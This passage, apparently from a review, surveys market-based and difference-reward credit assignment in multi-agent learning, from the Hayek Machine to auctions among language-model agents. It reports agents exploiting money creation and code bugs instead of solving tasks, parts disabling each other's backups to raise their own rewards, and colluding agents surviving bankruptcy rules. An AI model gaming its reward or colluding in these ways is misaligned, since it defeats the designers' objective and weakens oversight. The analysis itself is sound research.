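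The best run solved almost 90% of problems with goal stacks of 200 blocks in three colours. Hundreds of agents acted in turn on each problem. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks, about 1,000 "stackers" offered different ways to add right ones, and "closers" declared the problem finished. Among the other learning methods Baum and Durdanovic tried, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning reached at most 8 blocks, and genetic programming reached only three to five.

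The 200-block result relied on a supplied function that counts how many blocks at the bottom of the stack are already correct. The neural network needed the same function to reach 8 blocks. Without it, the Hayek Machine still had a large lead, solving problems of about 50 blocks compared with 4 for the neural network. The neural network's task was also easier in one respect, because it did not have to recognise when it had finished.

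The market did worse on other problems. The best run solved 9 of the 40 full Rush Hour puzzles at once, although genetic programming solved none. On Rubik's cube, progress stopped partway because the next useful sequence of moves was too long for mutation to find, and a payment rule can reward a useful program only once it exists.

### Breaking the rules on purpose

Baum and Durdanovic also ran versions that broke the conditions they had set. When agents could create money, for example because new agents arrived with outside funds, the system learned to exploit this instead of cooperating to solve the problems. Bugs in the code caused the same failure more than once. This is rule exploitation, like the forged credit that Lenat stopped by protecting part of EURISKO's code. Baum and Durdanovic give no scores for these runs, so the size of the loss is unknown.

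Money could also leak out too quickly. When the tax on computing was too high, the economy collapsed and left essentially random agents.

Another test changed only how the system chose winners. It drew each one at random, with probability proportional to its bid, as some classifier systems do. These runs never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

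Baum and Durdanovic see this as a failure of property rights, because an owner can no longer refuse to sell by outbidding the others. But the lottery also makes the system choose worse actions. If the best agent bids 100 and 999 others bid 50 each, the best agent wins only 0.2% of the time. A trained population would probably fail under such a lottery even if every agent had earned its wealth fairly. Training with the lottery and then letting the highest bidder win during testing would help separate the two effects.

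### Paying for the difference a part makes

Wolpert and Tumer's approach works without a market by giving each part a *difference reward*, which is the system's score minus what the score would be without that part. The harmful classifier rule that received 18 from an equal split would receive −10, because it cut the system's reward from 100 to 90. The breeders who selected quail partly for their effect on cage mates used a similar idea.

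*Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* gives the general form:

U(z) = G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ)

Here z is the set of all the parts' moves, G is the system's score, and U is the reward for part i. D can be any quantity that depends only on the other parts' moves, z₋ᵢ. If part i changes its move and the others don't, D stays the same, so U changes by exactly as much as G. Wolpert and Tumer call a reward that is aligned with the system's score in this way "factored".

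Setting D to zero pays every part the whole system's score. Each part's gain then matches the system's exactly, but *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* points out that a part of a large system may struggle to detect its own effect on that score. Suppose 101 parts each produce an output that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and the system's score is the sum. One part tries a new move that raises its average output by 1. The total varies with a standard deviation of about 10, so the part would need about 800 trials each of the old and new moves before the improvement was twice its standard error. If D is the sum of the other parts' outputs, their random variation cancels and about 8 trials of each are enough.

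*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* therefore treats *learnability*, how easily a part can learn to raise its reward, as separate from alignment. A reward can also be easy to learn from but badly aligned. For example, rewarding a rule each time it acts would quickly teach it to act all the time. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, it is not possible in general to give every part a reward that is both aligned and perfectly learnable. When parts interact, the effect of one part's move depends on what the others do, and no subtraction can remove that dependence without breaking the alignment.

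The choice of D also affects how much computation is needed. The *Aristocrat utility* compares a part's actual move with the average over its possible moves, and it is the easiest difference reward to learn from. With 100 parts and ten possible moves each, it can require 900 extra evaluations of the system per round, nine for each part. The wonderful life utility replaces each part's move with one fixed null value, so it needs only 100 extra evaluations, one for each part. It is usually much easier to learn from than the whole system's score, though not as easy as the Aristocrat utility. Even 100 evaluations are impractical if each one means running a large model again, and a system working in the real world may be unable to replay what happened without one of its parts.

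### Parts that overlap or cooperate

Difference rewards can mislead when parts overlap, because they match the whole system's gain only for one change at a time. Two identical parts that can each do the whole job both get a reward of 0, just as two identical experts look worthless when removed one at a time. An algorithm that deleted every part with a reward of 0 would delete both.

If a system scores 100 when two parts both work and 0 otherwise, each part has a difference reward of 100, and the total paid is twice what the system earned. This is harmless when the reward is only a training signal, but it would create money in a market where agents can spend what they receive.

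Parts can also raise each other's rewards without improving the system. Suppose a system scores 100, and would score 80 without part A or without part B because each has a backup. Each part's difference reward is the amount the score would drop without it, so both have a reward of 20. If A disables B's backup, the system still scores 100 but would score 0 without B, so B's reward rises to 100 while A's stays at 20. If B also disables A's backup, both have a reward of 100, but the system scores no higher and is more fragile, since losing either part would reduce its score to 0.

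A part acting alone has no reason to disable another part's backups, but two parts that can coordinate have a reason to disable each other's. This can still happen when the parts are trained separately if they share weights or a common ancestor, because a trait that disables other parts' backups then raises the rewards of parts that carry the same trait.

### An auction that rewards contribution

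Difference rewards are also a way to fix low bids in the Hayek Machine. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) note in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* that none of the earlier markets had a proof that their bidding schemes optimise the system's objective. Their market uses a *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

In the earlier example, B values the state at 100 and the newcomer values it at 90. If both bid what the state is worth to them, B wins, pays 90 and makes a profit of 10. This equals B's contribution, because the world would pay 10 less without B. B has no reason to bid 60, since a lower bid can't reduce the price it pays and might make B lose the auction.

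Chang and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which every agent bids the true long-run value of acting and the system as a whole acts optimally. In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its bid alone, but agents might still gain by colluding. The proof also does not show that learning agents will reach this equilibrium.

Paying the second price makes it harder to conserve money. B pays 90, but the earlier agents that prepared the state get the right incentive only if the seller receives the full 100, so someone has to add 10. If the seller receives only 90, the money balances but those agents are underpaid. Chang and colleagues solve this by giving every agent an exact clone, which makes the two highest bids equal. The clones also help protect the market against bubbles.

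With clones, however, every winner makes zero profit, because removing one of two identical agents changes nothing. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* that nobody would enter an agent in a market if they expected no profit, or copy their own agent if that would destroy its profit. This objection matters less in a system with one designer, because the agents can't choose whether to take part.

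Gemp and colleagues simulated a network without exact clones, in which agents translate a text from one language to another in several steps. With only one agent for each step, a buyer often had no competitor and could bid almost nothing, so earlier agents could not cover their costs and the market collapsed. A second-price auction that paid sellers the full bid prevented this, but the operator had to add $0.88 at one point in a task worth $1.

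Competition between similar agents was enough to restore the market. When winners paid their own bids, two of the four bidding methods worked with two agents per step, and all four methods worked with four agents per step. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) support this in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, where they prove that the loss from strategic bidding shrinks toward zero as rival agents become nearly as good as the best one. They checked this in simulated auctions for single prompts, where agents do not resell work along a chain.

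### Markets of language models

Gemp and colleagues then built markets in which language models bought and resold partly finished work. The winner always paid its own bid. The table shows success rates on two research tasks with two methods of learning how much to bid, *mirror descent* and PPO. The last column shows results for a single agent that used the same language model and had access to all the sources.

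| Task | Market with mirror descent | Market with PPO | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining facts from four databases | 73.4% | 40.0% | 48.4% |
| Answering questions from ten paragraphs | 85.0% | 58.0% | 84.8% |

The same payment rule produced both the best and the worst results, depending on how the agents learned to bid. Mirror descent raises an agent's bid after a loss and lowers it after a win. PPO compares each profit with the agent's recent average. As competition increased, even winning bids earned less than that average, so they counted as failures and the agents learned to bid too low. PPO did work on a third task, where a market for checking and revising mathematics answers scored 74.8%, compared with 72.6% for a model instructed to manage the process.

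The agents also based their bids on ratings from a separate, central language model, which read the work so far and judged how useful each agent would be. On the question-answering task, the ratings raised the total cost to about eight times that of the single agent, for the same accuracy. Comparing the auction with simply giving each step to the highest-rated agent would show how much the auction adds.

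Gemp and colleagues train small networks to bid because language models are poor at estimating their own chances of success and costs. *MarketBench* (2026) tested these estimates in software engineering. A short summary of a model's past performance improved its estimates, but they remained far from the best possible.

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by fixing each agent's bid when the agent enters. The system is a Hayek Machine whose agents are prompts for one language model. A newcomer bids slightly more than its strongest competitor, so it wins once and gets a trial. If it can't earn back what it pays, it goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up close to the true market value if the same situation keeps recurring, payoffs are stable, and near-best newcomers keep arriving. The last condition is demanding, as the Rubik's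 cube experiments showed.

On mathematics problems, the market's best run scored 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent without the market's limits on each agent's role and answer length. But the market's average over runs was only 43.9%. On financial research, the market averaged 52.5%, compared with 45.0% for a single agent. Without the auction it averaged 48.0%, a difference of less than one question on a test of 20. Removing the step that creates new agents by correcting failed ones lowered the average to 26.0%. The evidence that replacing bad prompts helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the auction helps.

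The market may also break Baum and Durdanovic's condition that money be conserved. Newcomers start with a fixed sum, and the published procedure doesn't deduct it from the parent's wealth. When a newcomer bids too much, some of this new money goes to the previous winner. If an agent goes bankrupt, the system limits the damage by replaying the task and restoring the survivors' earlier wealth, but it doesn't reverse payments the bankrupt agent made on earlier tasks. Qi and colleagues didn't test a variant that charged parents for their children's starting money, which would show whether agents had been relying on that money.

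Bankruptcy is also a weak defence against collusion. Qi and colleagues show that payments among colluding agents cancel out, so the group's total wealth depends only on its dealings with outsiders. Bankruptcy is certain to remove the group only if every subgroup that might survive loses money overall. A group that breaks even can persist and may become a monopoly. Gemp and colleagues leave collusion and malicious bidding to future work.

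Nobody has yet tested the formal guarantees in a large market of language models. Gemp and colleagues' question-answering market had only 13 agents. The Hayek Machine had more than 1,000, but they were much simpler programs, and it had no proof of optimality. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) suggest dividing the world into separate goods, so that many agents could work at once and each would need to value only the goods it buys. They report no experiments, and they say the most pressing need is to prove that such markets converge and find good solutions.
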